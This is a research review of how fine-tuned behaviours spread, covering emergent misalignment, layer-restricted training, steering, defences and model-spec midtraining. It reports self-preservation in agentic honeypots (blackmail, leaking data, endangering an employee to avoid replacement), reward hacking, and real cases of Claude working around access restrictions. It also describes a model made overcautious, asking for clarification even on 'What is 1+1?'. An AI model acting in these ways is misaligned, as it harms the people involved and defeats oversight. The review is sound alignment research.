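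### Predictions for a new model

A developer would want a line fitted on some models to predict how another will behave. To test this, the team left out one model at a time and fitted the line to the other four. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the left-out model's own average.

The median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice, where 7 of the 50 tests had a negative R². The typical error was about 10 percentage points in both cases. This accuracy would be good enough to warn a developer that a behaviour will probably spread, but not to certify that a model is safe.

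OLMo 3 was the clearest exception. When it learned unsafe advice about extreme sports, its slope for medical questions was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models. For cooking questions after the same training, the line fitted to the other models predicted OLMo's unsafe rate with an R² of −6.81. That rate hardly varied, so even small errors could produce a low R², but the typical error was still 14.3 points. Nobody knows why OLMo fell so far from the line the other models share.

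The evidence is also limited to supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates written answers, and to models with at most 14 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can also cause emergent misalignment in reasoning models, but no one has checked whether those models follow the same lines. The models that showed the most misalignment after training on insecure code were far larger.

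The training data also contained no good answers on other topics, which would have penalized a broad rule. The line therefore describes what happens when a trainer changes only the settings and does nothing else to break the tie between a broad rule and a narrow one.

### Training only some layers

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each working on the previous layer's output. Mukherjee and colleagues also trained just three consecutive layers at a time, freezing the rest, and found a setting that did change the slope for unsafe advice.

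Medical training gave a slope of 0.63 on home-repair questions when it updated the first three layers and 0.37 when it updated the last three. Training the last three layers gave the lower slope in all ten pairs of topics and in 48 of 50 comparisons within individual models. For the larger Qwen model, training only the last three layers lowered the slope by a median of 0.28 compared with training every layer.

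Training only early layers sometimes made the slope steeper than ordinary fine-tuning did. In OLMo, after medical training, the slope for extreme sports was 1.15 when only the first three layers were trained, 0.82 with all layers and 0.69 with only the last three.

Because a lower slope can come with a higher intercept, the team also compared the rates directly. They found 302 pairs of runs with nearly equal in-domain rates, where one run trained the first three layers and the other trained the last three. Across all pairs, training the last layers lowered the out-of-domain rate by a median of only 2 percentage points. When both in-domain rates were at least 50%, it lowered the out-of-domain rate by a median of 28 points and gave the lower rate in 94% of pairs.

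That is good evidence of real narrowing in models that have learned the behaviour well. But it comes mostly from one model, the larger Qwen, which accounted for 228 of the 302 pairs.

The choice of layers to train made almost no difference to sycophancy. Models were about as sycophantic on new topics as on the training topic, whether Mukherjee and colleagues trained the first layers or the last. They suggest that sycophancy generalizes so easily that new topics are in effect no different from the training topic.

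The form of the prompts may help explain this. In the team's examples, the user gives a name and states a mistaken belief, such as that people with high blood sugar can lower their insulin dose without seeing a doctor. If the prompts on other topics have the same form, the model has nearly the same task each time, and Askin and colleagues found that misalignment spreads readily when the task stays the same.

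Training only late layers can also narrow abilities that developers want to spread. The team trained the larger Qwen model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, then tested it on passages from other sources and in other languages. The slope was again shallower when the team trained only later layers. A developer who used this method to contain bad advice might therefore get a model that also applies useful lessons less widely.

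### Where a behaviour can be switched on

The choice of which layers to train may matter because early or middle layers hold general concepts such as "malicious assistant", and training those layers changes the concepts directly. As independent evidence for such a concept, *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* reports that an internal persona direction in Qwen2.5 models causes their broad misbehaviour.

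Mukherjee and colleagues looked for a link using activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it writes but leaves its weights alone. For each layer, they took the average activations of a misaligned Qwen model on unsafe medical answers and subtracted its average activations on safe ones. They added the resulting vector v to the activations h of the original model at that layer:

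h′ = h + λv

They varied the strength λ from 1 to 8 and fitted a line for each layer, as they had for training.

Steering produced the most unsafe answers in the middle layers and few in the early or late ones. The slope showed no consistent trend with depth under steering, but under training it fell almost steadily and was generally steepest in the earliest layers. If access to a general concept explained the slopes, one might instead expect training to give the steepest slope in the middle layers, where steering works best.

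The steering slopes were noisy, particularly in layers where steering had little effect, so the researchers could have missed a weak trend. Still, the layer where a behaviour is easiest to switch on does not seem to be the layer where training spreads it furthest. The researchers do not settle on a reason.

### Putting other defences on the probit scale

The defences that Kaczér and colleagues tested are a useful check on the idea that regularization only moves a model along the line. Their published rates are easy to convert to the probit scale.

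A KL penalty of 0.1 lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's misalignment rate after medical training from 51.7% to 35.8% on medical questions and from 19.8% to 1.6% on general ones. On the probit scale, these are falls of 0.41 and 1.30. If the general rate had followed the medical rate along a line with a slope of 0.6 on that scale, it would have fallen only to about 14%, and even with a slope of 1, only to about 10%. On these figures, the KL penalty moved the model well off the line.

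That calculation is flawed because incoherent answers did not count as misaligned. Incoherent answers made up 32% of the undefended model's medical answers, compared with 4% under the KL penalty. This lowered the undefended model's in-domain misalignment rate, so the drop under the KL penalty looked smaller than it was. Mukherjee and colleagues' rule about incoherent answers might have excluded the undefended model.

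One way to correct for this is to divide each rate by the share of coherent answers. The table gives the shift each defence caused, with and without the correction. Negative numbers are decreases.

| Defence (medical data, 7B model) | In-domain, all answers | General, all answers | In-domain, coherent only | General, coherent only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, 0.03 | +0.02 | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.49 |
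| KL penalty, 0.1 | −0.41 | −1.30 | −1.04 | −1.38 |
| Persona vectors | −0.58 | −2.08 | −1.22 | −2.16 |
| Inoculation prompting | +0.02 | −0.45 | −0.37 | −0.50 |
| 5% random good data | +0.01 | −0.85 | −0.02 | −0.87 |
| 5% selected good data | +0.02 | −1.32 | +0.02 | −1.37 |

The correction makes a large difference to the KL penalty. Among coherent answers, the penalty of 0.1 lowered the in-domain rate by 1.04 and the general rate by 1.38, so a line through both models has a slope of 1.33. The same calculation for the other three datasets gives slopes of about 1.2 for code, 1.6 for security and 1.7 for legal advice. All four are steeper than the slopes of about 0.6 to 0.8 that Mukherjee and colleagues give as examples of training every layer on medical advice.

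But their test questions were about specific topics, while Kaczér and colleagues used general, open-ended prompts. The line for open-ended prompts could be steeper. So the KL penalty may narrow the behaviour somewhat, but these results don't establish that it does. The same doubt applies to inoculation prompting and, to a lesser degree, to persona vectors.

It doesn't apply to mixed-in good data. The selected examples lowered the general rate by about as much as the KL penalty did, but the in-domain rate did not fall, however it is counted, so no line with a finite positive slope can pass through those two models.

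Kaczér and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model is a cleaner test because fewer of its answers were incoherent. In this model, the selected data lowered the medical rate by 0.13 and the general rate by 1.04, nearly 8 times as much.

All of these figures come from single training runs, and the two studies used different judges and questions. When a measured rate is very low, a few answers can shift its probit a good deal, so the exact size of the fall under persona vectors means little. A better test would train the undefended model at many learning rates, draw the line for the general prompts, and see where the defended models fall relative to it. So far, mixed-in data is the only one of these defences that has clearly moved a model off the line.

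This makes sense, because the line describes how a behaviour spreads when the data don't show where it should stop, and the good answers supply that information. The behaviour could still look narrower on the general questions than it is if the model has learned the kind of hidden cue that Dubiński and colleagues found.

### Penalizing a few internal features

A penalty on the right part of the network can also change the spread, and not only the strength of learning, without any new examples. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) looked for the internal features that produce broad misalignment and penalized only those. Their main model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which they trained on bad financial advice.

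They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They found the features that changed most when the model became misaligned, then tested each by steering. They kept the 20 features for which strengthening the change made the original model misbehave and reversing it made the misaligned model behave better.

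During a fresh round of fine-tuning, they added a penalty whenever one of these features moved in the harmful direction. For a feature that misalignment strengthens, the penalty is

λ · max(0, z − z₀)²

where z is the feature's activation in the model under training and z₀ is its activation in the original. For features that misalignment weakens, the sign of the difference is reversed. Movement in the harmless direction costs nothing.

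Without the penalty, misalignment on general questions was 40%. A moderate penalty lowered it to 21% with little change in how often the model gave bad financial advice. A penalty 100 times stronger lowered misalignment on general questions to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers became incoherent.

The same 20 features also worked when the team trained models on other kinds of bad answers, including health, legal and career advice. With one fixed penalty strength, general misalignment fell by an average of 93% across six datasets, while the rate of the trained behaviour fell by only about 4%. A relative fall of about 4% is small on the probit scale unless the rate starts very close to 100%. From a starting rate of 90%, it is a shift of about 0.19, whereas a 93% fall from a general rate of 40% is a shift of about 1.66.

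These runs therefore also fell off the line. The evidence is somewhat stronger than for the KL penalty because the researchers used two random seeds for each dataset. They also compared their method directly with a KL penalty, inoculation prompting and two kinds of steering. At similar levels of in-domain learning, their method suppressed general misalignment more than any of the alternatives did.

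The choice of features was essential, since penalizing random ones did not reduce misalignment. This may be why the activation-distance penalty did so little in Kaczér and colleagues' tests. That penalty applied to any change in activations, whether or not the change was related to harm.

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze the last 12 of the model's 32 layers and used no penalty, general misalignment was 38%, almost the same as when they trained every layer. The later layers seem to contribute little to the spread, as expected if training them alone gives a shallow slope.

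With more training epochs, however, general misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. It also returned when the team froze the layers after the one with the penalized features, so the model had not simply worked around the penalty in those later layers.

They then searched the newly misaligned model and found other features in the same layer that could produce the behaviour. The model had apparently learned the broad rule, which still fitted every training example, through features the first penalty did not cover. Penalizing both the old and the new features kept misalignment lower. Without a penalty, training length mostly changes how strongly a model learns a behaviour, but with this one it also affected whether the behaviour stayed narrow.

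### Early stopping and saturated scores

Early-stopping results seem to contradict the claim that training length only moves a model along the line. In Schreiber and Goldstein's insecure-code runs, some models learned nearly all of the task before they showed any detectable misalignment. Their misalignment then rose sharply while their task scores barely changed.

The correlations look like further evidence. Across the runs' checkpoints, loss of truthfulness had an average correlation of 0.62 with task progress. Misalignment on the unfinished sentences had almost no correlation with task progress (0.07), although the two should rise together if they lie on a line with a positive slope.

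A saturated task score could produce the same pattern. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes insecure code in 99% of its answers at step 8 and 99.99% at step 40. A plot of task progress would look nearly flat after step 8, but on the probit scale the rate rises from 2.33 to 3.72. With a slope of 0.6, this would raise an out-of-domain misalignment rate of 3% to about 15%. Misalignment would then seem to emerge after the model had finished learning the task, even though the model had stayed on the line throughout.

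Ordinary tests can't detect such a change in the task score. If all 256 answers in a test are insecure, the formula with the half-count gives a probit of about 2.89, and no model can score higher on that test, even if it has learned the task more strongly.

The runs in which the task score could still rise are also inconclusive. The last safe checkpoint came at 75% of the task in one Qwen run and 87% in a Llama run, so misalignment became detectable while both models were still learning to write insecure code. The line predicts this, but a real delay between learning the task and spreading the behaviour could also end before the task is fully learned.

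Putting these runs on the probit scale would help, but Schreiber and Goldstein's scores don't give the share of answers that were harmful.

The two tests of spread also often disagreed. Of the 15 insecure-code runs in which a model became either misaligned on the unfinished sentences or less truthful, only five showed both changes. Spread presumably progresses separately for each kind of question, so a model can still answer one kind safely when its answers to another have already become much worse.

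Saturation seems the simpler explanation, because Mukherjee and colleagues found that learning rate and number of epochs mostly left models on the same line. But they compared completed runs, each with its own schedule of falling learning rates, and did not plot checkpoints from the middle of a run. Researchers could compare such checkpoints with completed runs that learned equally little. They would need a measure of in-domain learning that saturates later, such as the probability the model gives to a whole insecure answer, which keeps changing after nearly every sampled answer is insecure. If the checkpoints still had lower out-of-domain rates than the completed runs, early stopping would be changing the spread itself.

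## Teaching the reasons behind a preference

When training examples fit both a narrow rule and a broad one, mixing in good answers settles which one the network learns by showing where a behaviour should stop. Trainers can also try to settle this by explaining the reasons behind the examples. Several AI companies have written a model spec, a document that describes how a model should behave and often gives reasons. They then fine-tune the model on conversations that follow the spec, but those conversations may also be consistent with other reasons.

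In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage between pretraining and this fine-tuning. In midtraining, a model learns to predict the text of ordinary-looking documents, as in pretraining, but the trainers choose the documents. Here they used documents about the spec, written by another language model. They hoped that a model that already knew the reasons behind the preferences would generalize from the fine-tuning examples as intended.

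### One set of cheese preferences, two explanations

In the simplest experiment, two copies of Llama 3.1 8B learned from the same chats about cheese, in which the assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie. These preferences could reflect a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or only a taste for certain cheeses.

Before the cheese chats, one copy trained on documents that attributed the preferences to affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to American culture. After the chats, the first copy consistently preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Both copies trained on the same chats, so the difference must have come from the documents.

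But documents that praise affordability could make a model favour cheap things even without the cheese data. As a control, the team trained further copies on the documents and general chat data, but not the cheese data. Averaged over four training runs, these copies showed the new values less strongly than copies trained on both the documents and the cheese data. The effect therefore seemed to come from the two in combination.

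Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment outside Anthropic on six small models and tested for this joint effect directly. If T is a model's score for a value, the joint effect is

T(documents, cheese) − T(no documents, cheese) − T(documents, no cheese) + T(no documents, no cheese)

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model scores 0.50 with neither kind of training, 0.52 with cheese alone, 0.60 with documents alone and 0.75 with both. The joint effect is 0.75 − 0.52 − 0.60 + 0.50 = 0.13. It would be zero if the two effects were additive. The table shows the measured values, with an asterisk where the 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

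| Model | Affordability | America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | +0.160* |
| Gemma | +0.115* | +0.043* |
| OLMo | −0.008 | +0.092* |
| Qwen | −0.025 | +0.020 |
| Mistral Nemo | +0.199* | +0.010 |
| Granite | +0.084* | +0.062* |

Seven of the twelve effects are significant, one of them barely. Llama, the model in the original experiment, showed a joint effect for America but not for affordability. In OLMo, Qwen and Mistral Nemo, the America documents produced stronger pro-American answers without the cheese data than with it. Baines and colleagues had only one training run per condition and lacked some of the original data and scoring code, which may partly explain the uneven results. The effect seems to exist, but it is small and unreliable in models of this size.

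Simplicity bias may explain a joint effect. If documents about affordability make that concept easier for the network to use, the same cheese chats will strengthen it more than they strengthen the alternatives. Researchers could check this by measuring the concept's extractability before and after midtraining.

### From conversations to an agent facing replacement

Li and colleagues then tested the method on agentic misalignment, where a model acting as an agent can do something unethical to protect itself or its goals. In the test, the model handles a company's email and discovers that it may be replaced. It could prevent this by, for instance, leaking company data or endangering an employee. The fine-tuning examples were very different from this situation, since each was a single exchange in a conversation.

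The team wrote a spec about self-preservation for this experiment. It explained how fear of termination can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the ends justify the means. It also drew on Buddhist writing about impermanence.

The main comparison was with deliberative alignment, in which the fine-tuning examples include written reasoning about the spec. Baines and colleagues later re-measured the released models. The table gives the original average rate of misaligned behaviour, followed by the re-measured rate.

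| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| General chat training only | 68% / 67% | 54% / 51% |
| Examples with reasoning | 48% / 48% | 14% / 14% |
| Documents, then examples with reasoning | 5% / 3% | 7% / 11% |

Baines and colleagues trained the last kind of model themselves and got 6% for Qwen2.5 and 11% for Qwen3, close to the original figures. The documents made much more difference to Qwen2.5, because the examples alone had already produced most of the improvement in Qwen3. In both models, documents followed by examples without reasoning also did better than examples with reasoning.

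More examples could partly replace the documents. Li and colleagues kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens and varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000. At every number of examples tested, models that had trained on the documents did better. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer examples to reach the same misalignment rate, while Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer without written reasoning and 10 times fewer with it. These comparisons don't count the tokens in the documents, and each data point comes from one training run.

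At the largest sizes, however, Qwen3 trained on examples with reasoning showed close to zero misalignment with or without the documents. This could mean that enough reasoning-based training makes the documents unnecessary, or that the test had become too easy to show a remaining difference. Li and colleagues say that only harder tests could settle which explanation is right.

### Rules with and without reasons

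A spec can list rules with or without explaining them. An explained rule might generalize better because a model can apply the reason to cases the rule doesn't mention. But values are vague, and a longer list of explicit rules would cover more cases.

To compare these options, Li and colleagues wrote three specs with the same five core rules. The first stated only the rules, the second added the values and motivations behind each rule, and the third divided each rule into many subrules, which made it about as long as the second. The amounts of midtraining and fine-tuning data were the same for all three.

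Both longer specs reduced misalignment compared with the bare rules. The explanations did better than the subrules against one particular failure, in which a model reinterprets its own safety policy to justify a harmful act:

| Spec | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

Giving reasons had a clear advantage in Qwen2.5 but only a small one in Qwen3, where there was little misuse to remove. The experiment is stronger evidence that a spec should include more than bare rules than that it must include the reasons for them.

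### Advice on other people's dilemmas

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied the same question in Anthropic's models. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on three "honeypot" tests, which tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The team first trained it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant always resisted the temptation, but this lowered the rate only to 15%.

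They then generated new answers to such scenarios with a system prompt that encouraged ethical reflection, and removed the prompt before training. The assistant still refused the bait every time, but it now also tended to discuss its values and obligations. Training on these answers lowered the rate to about 3%. The models' separate thinking mode was off, so the reasoning was in the visible answers.

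In the most efficient dataset, which contains no such scenarios, a user faces the dilemma and asks the assistant for advice. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. For example, they might ask whether an automated system should be able to shut down more of a power grid without human approval. The assistant gives a thoughtful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's version of a model spec.

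| Training data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, bait refused | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| Test-like scenarios, with ethical reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice on dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |
| Advice, user prompts not revised | About 3 million | 2% |
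| Advice, answers not revised | About 3 million | 19% |

The last two rows show results for data produced without some of the steps. In the full process, Claude improved each user's prompt and later rewrote each answer with the relevant part of the constitution to refer to. Without the rewritten answers, the advice had almost no effect, so the format alone can't explain the result.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching principles can work better than demonstrating good behaviour alone. This seems plausible, but rewriting an answer to fit the constitution may make its advice more careful or better informed, as well as changing the reasons it gives. A stricter test would keep each recommendation fixed and vary only the explanation.

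Comparing the advice with the large set of test-like scenarios helps separate how broadly a preference generalizes from how strongly it was learned. Both reduced misbehaviour on the honeypots to about 1%, but the model trained on advice did better on a broader automated audit of its behaviour. This is consistent with the advice having taught something more general. However, both honeypot scores were close to zero, so they may not reveal some difference in how strongly the models had learned to behave well.

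This also differs from the results of Askin and colleagues, who found that misalignment spread less readily when the task changed. Here the training task was giving advice and the test task was acting alone with tools. To produce the advice data, the team described the failure that worried them, a model's willingness to take extreme action in its own interests, and asked a model for relevant principles from the constitution. The data therefore addressed the same failure as the honeypots, despite their different form.

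The team reduced misbehaviour further by training the model on well-behaved answers that followed a system prompt telling it to stop at nothing. This fits the earlier account of inoculation prompting, in which a prompt weakens what the model learns from bad answers. Here, the prompt presumably made good answers less likely to begin with, so the model learned more from them.

### Constitution documents and stories

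The same team also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. They attributed the original misbehaviour to safety training that consisted mostly of chats. In unfamiliar agentic situations, they thought, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. In support of this, Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more in a sabotage test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, so some of its good behaviour apparently depended on an incidental feature, the name.

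Training on a large set of documents that emphasized positive stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The rate was still falling as the set approached 350 million tokens. Documents also taught the constitution's contents better than chats with the same information. But the trained models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, so they had not fully taken on the character that the documents described.

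Reinforcement learning could have erased these gains. To test this, the team took four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of which had trained on constitution documents, and rewarded them for harmless behaviour. The three versions trained on the documents kept their advantage throughout the run. This was a favourable case because the rewards and the documents favoured the same behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when the rewards encourage cheating.

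Their last experiment varied the reinforcement learning itself. Most of the existing tasks were harmful requests in a plain chat. The team kept the requests but added longer, more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools that the model never needed. Misbehaviour on the honeypots then fell somewhat faster during training, though no training task required the model to act as an agent. One explanation is that the model could no longer use the presence of tools to distinguish the tests from the safety training. The team changed the system prompts and the tools together, so the improvement may not be due to the tools alone.

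### A few conflicting examples

Training on documents may determine which of two rules a model learns when its examples fit both equally well, but the documents have less influence once the examples fit one rule better. Baines and colleagues tested this in an invented world where an AI clerk assigns trading crews to voyages. The clerk can follow a charter, which ranks crews by criteria such as skill and how few voyages they have had that year, or it can choose the cheapest crew. The team trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about one kind of clerk or the other. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which both rules led to the same crew.

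On new assignments where the rules disagreed, the model with charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the model with profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. This effect was much larger than in the cheese experiment. But when the team replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that contradicted the documents, the rates fell to 13% for following the charter and 46% for choosing the cheapest crew. The share of levels that greatly reduced goal misgeneralization in CoinRun was also 2%.

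The unequal falls are roughly what simplicity bias would predict. Choosing the lowest price is a simpler rule than applying several criteria in order, so the same number of examples moves a model further towards it.

In conversation, both charter models still described the charter accurately and endorsed it about equally often, but one now rarely followed it when assigning crews. A developer who only asked the models about their values would have missed the change.

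The documents held up somewhat better in Li and colleagues' email test. Baines and colleagues replaced some of the good fine-tuning answers with answers that violated the spec, and Qwen2.5 misbehaved at these rates:

| Answers that violate the spec | With documents | Without documents |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6% | 44% |
| 2% | 31% | 65% |

The documents kept the rate lower at both levels, but it rose at least as much with them as without them. Without the documents, the model was already close to the 67% it had shown before any alignment training, so it had little room to get worse. With 20% bad answers, the model with documents also reached 67%. Qwen3 returned to its starting rate only with 80% bad answers.

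### Rules that no example demonstrates

This kind of training is meant to get a model to also follow the parts of a spec that its examples never illustrate. To test this, Baines and colleagues included all seven of the charter's clauses in the documents but gave examples for only five. GLM-4.5-Air then followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model trained on unrelated documents. In a model with 27 billion parameters, the figures were 37% and 26%. Both gains shrank when the documents described the two clauses without showing a clerk applying them.

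A second test used an invented version of Python with eight unusual rules. After midtraining, GLM-4.5-Air used the four rules reserved for testing in 75% of the cases that called for them. After fine-tuning on 1,024 examples, most of which demonstrated only the other four rules, the rate fell to 50%. Fine-tuning narrowed what the model had learned from the midtraining documents, possibly because code that ignored the reserved rules fitted the examples just as well.

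These results are better evidence about teaching rules than about teaching the reasons for them, because the background text for the charter documents described the clerk's aim as applying the charter exactly and didn't explain why any clause was there. Li and colleagues' comparison of specs suggests that a spec with good explanations might do better on cases the demonstrations didn't cover. Most of the conditions also had only one training run.

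The effect was also weaker when reinforcement learning replaced ordinary fine-tuning. In a Gemma model, charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points after ordinary fine-tuning on the ambiguous assignments, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning on the same kind of assignments without written reasoning. When Baines and colleagues allowed written reasoning, the model often considered the charter's criteria, sometimes quoting them word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

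### Results from other companies

In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), researchers trained a model similar to o4-mini on 340 million tokens of fictional scenarios in which AIs behave well, and another copy on scenarios in which AIs behave badly. The first copy did better on questions closely based on the scenarios. But the two behaved about equally well on most conversation tests, and on agentic tests neither differed clearly from a model trained without the scenarios.

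One possible reason is that documents about AI misbehaviour make the subject more prominent to the model, however the stories end. The experiment also left out the step that Li and colleagues' method depends on. After midtraining, the model was trained on reasoning, mathematics and code, but not on good behaviour, so there were no ambiguous examples of good conduct for the documents to explain. The negative result is therefore evidence against using stories about AI alone as a remedy, but it is less informative about combining documents with examples.

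Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a closer adaptation of the method, using Gemini 3 Flash. The team wrote documents describing a Gemini with certain good traits and chats in which the assistant showed them. The chats were single exchanges giving advice, while the tests included long conversations with a deluded user and agentic tasks that put the model under pressure. Fine-tuning on the chats improved results on all four safety tests. Midtraining on the documents improved results on most of them, often adding to the gain from the chats, but only after weeks of failed attempts. Early versions could recite the traits but didn't reliably act on them.

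The team also saw a good trait generalize too broadly when they tried to teach the model to ask for clarification of unclear requests. Each example looked reasonable, but the model then asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Nearly every example contained an unclear request, so "always ask" fit the examples as well as "ask when the request is unclear". A spec that explains when other considerations outweigh a trait might prevent this. The team's most successful document explained such trade-offs, but they didn't test whether that was why it worked.

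Baines and colleagues also cite Cho and colleagues (2026), who found that training on constitution documents helped in several settings but helped less when a model had to resist active pressure.

### Good test results and behaviour elsewhere

Much of this evidence comes from a few related tests, and a model can do well on those without behaving well in general. Kutasov and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests but misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, in situations far from its training. The better audit result for the advice data is some evidence that its gains extended beyond the tests. But the audit also covers a limited set of situations, and Anthropic designed both the training and the audit.

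Documents may also fail to change associations that a model already has. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained models on documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as acceptable. They hoped this would prevent broad misalignment if the models later learned to reward hack. The models did speak favourably of reward hacking, but they still became strongly misaligned after learning to do it, whereas inoculation prompting prevented this. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can steer generalization predictably when they add a new association, but do not easily override an old one. A model has few existing associations with a fictional charter, which may be why the documents worked so well there until the examples contradicted them.

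Anthropic's own researchers are not confident that the problem is solved. Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement in a statement of research plans, with no experiment that outsiders can examine, but it is notable because Lindsey leads work on explaining misbehaviour in models that received this kind of training.

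Reports from actual use are consistent with Lindsey's view. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website. The company judged the effects minimal. These cases show that good behaviour on the honeypots does not extend to every situation, but they do not show whether teaching reasons helped, because nobody knows how often the same models would have done these things without that teaching.

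However, training with rewards instead of documents can also spread good behaviour widely without a separate stage that teaches the reasons for it, at least when the training scenarios are realistic and target general traits. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded OpenAI models for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. Behaviour improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in domains absent from training, and the gains persisted when testers tried to undermine them.
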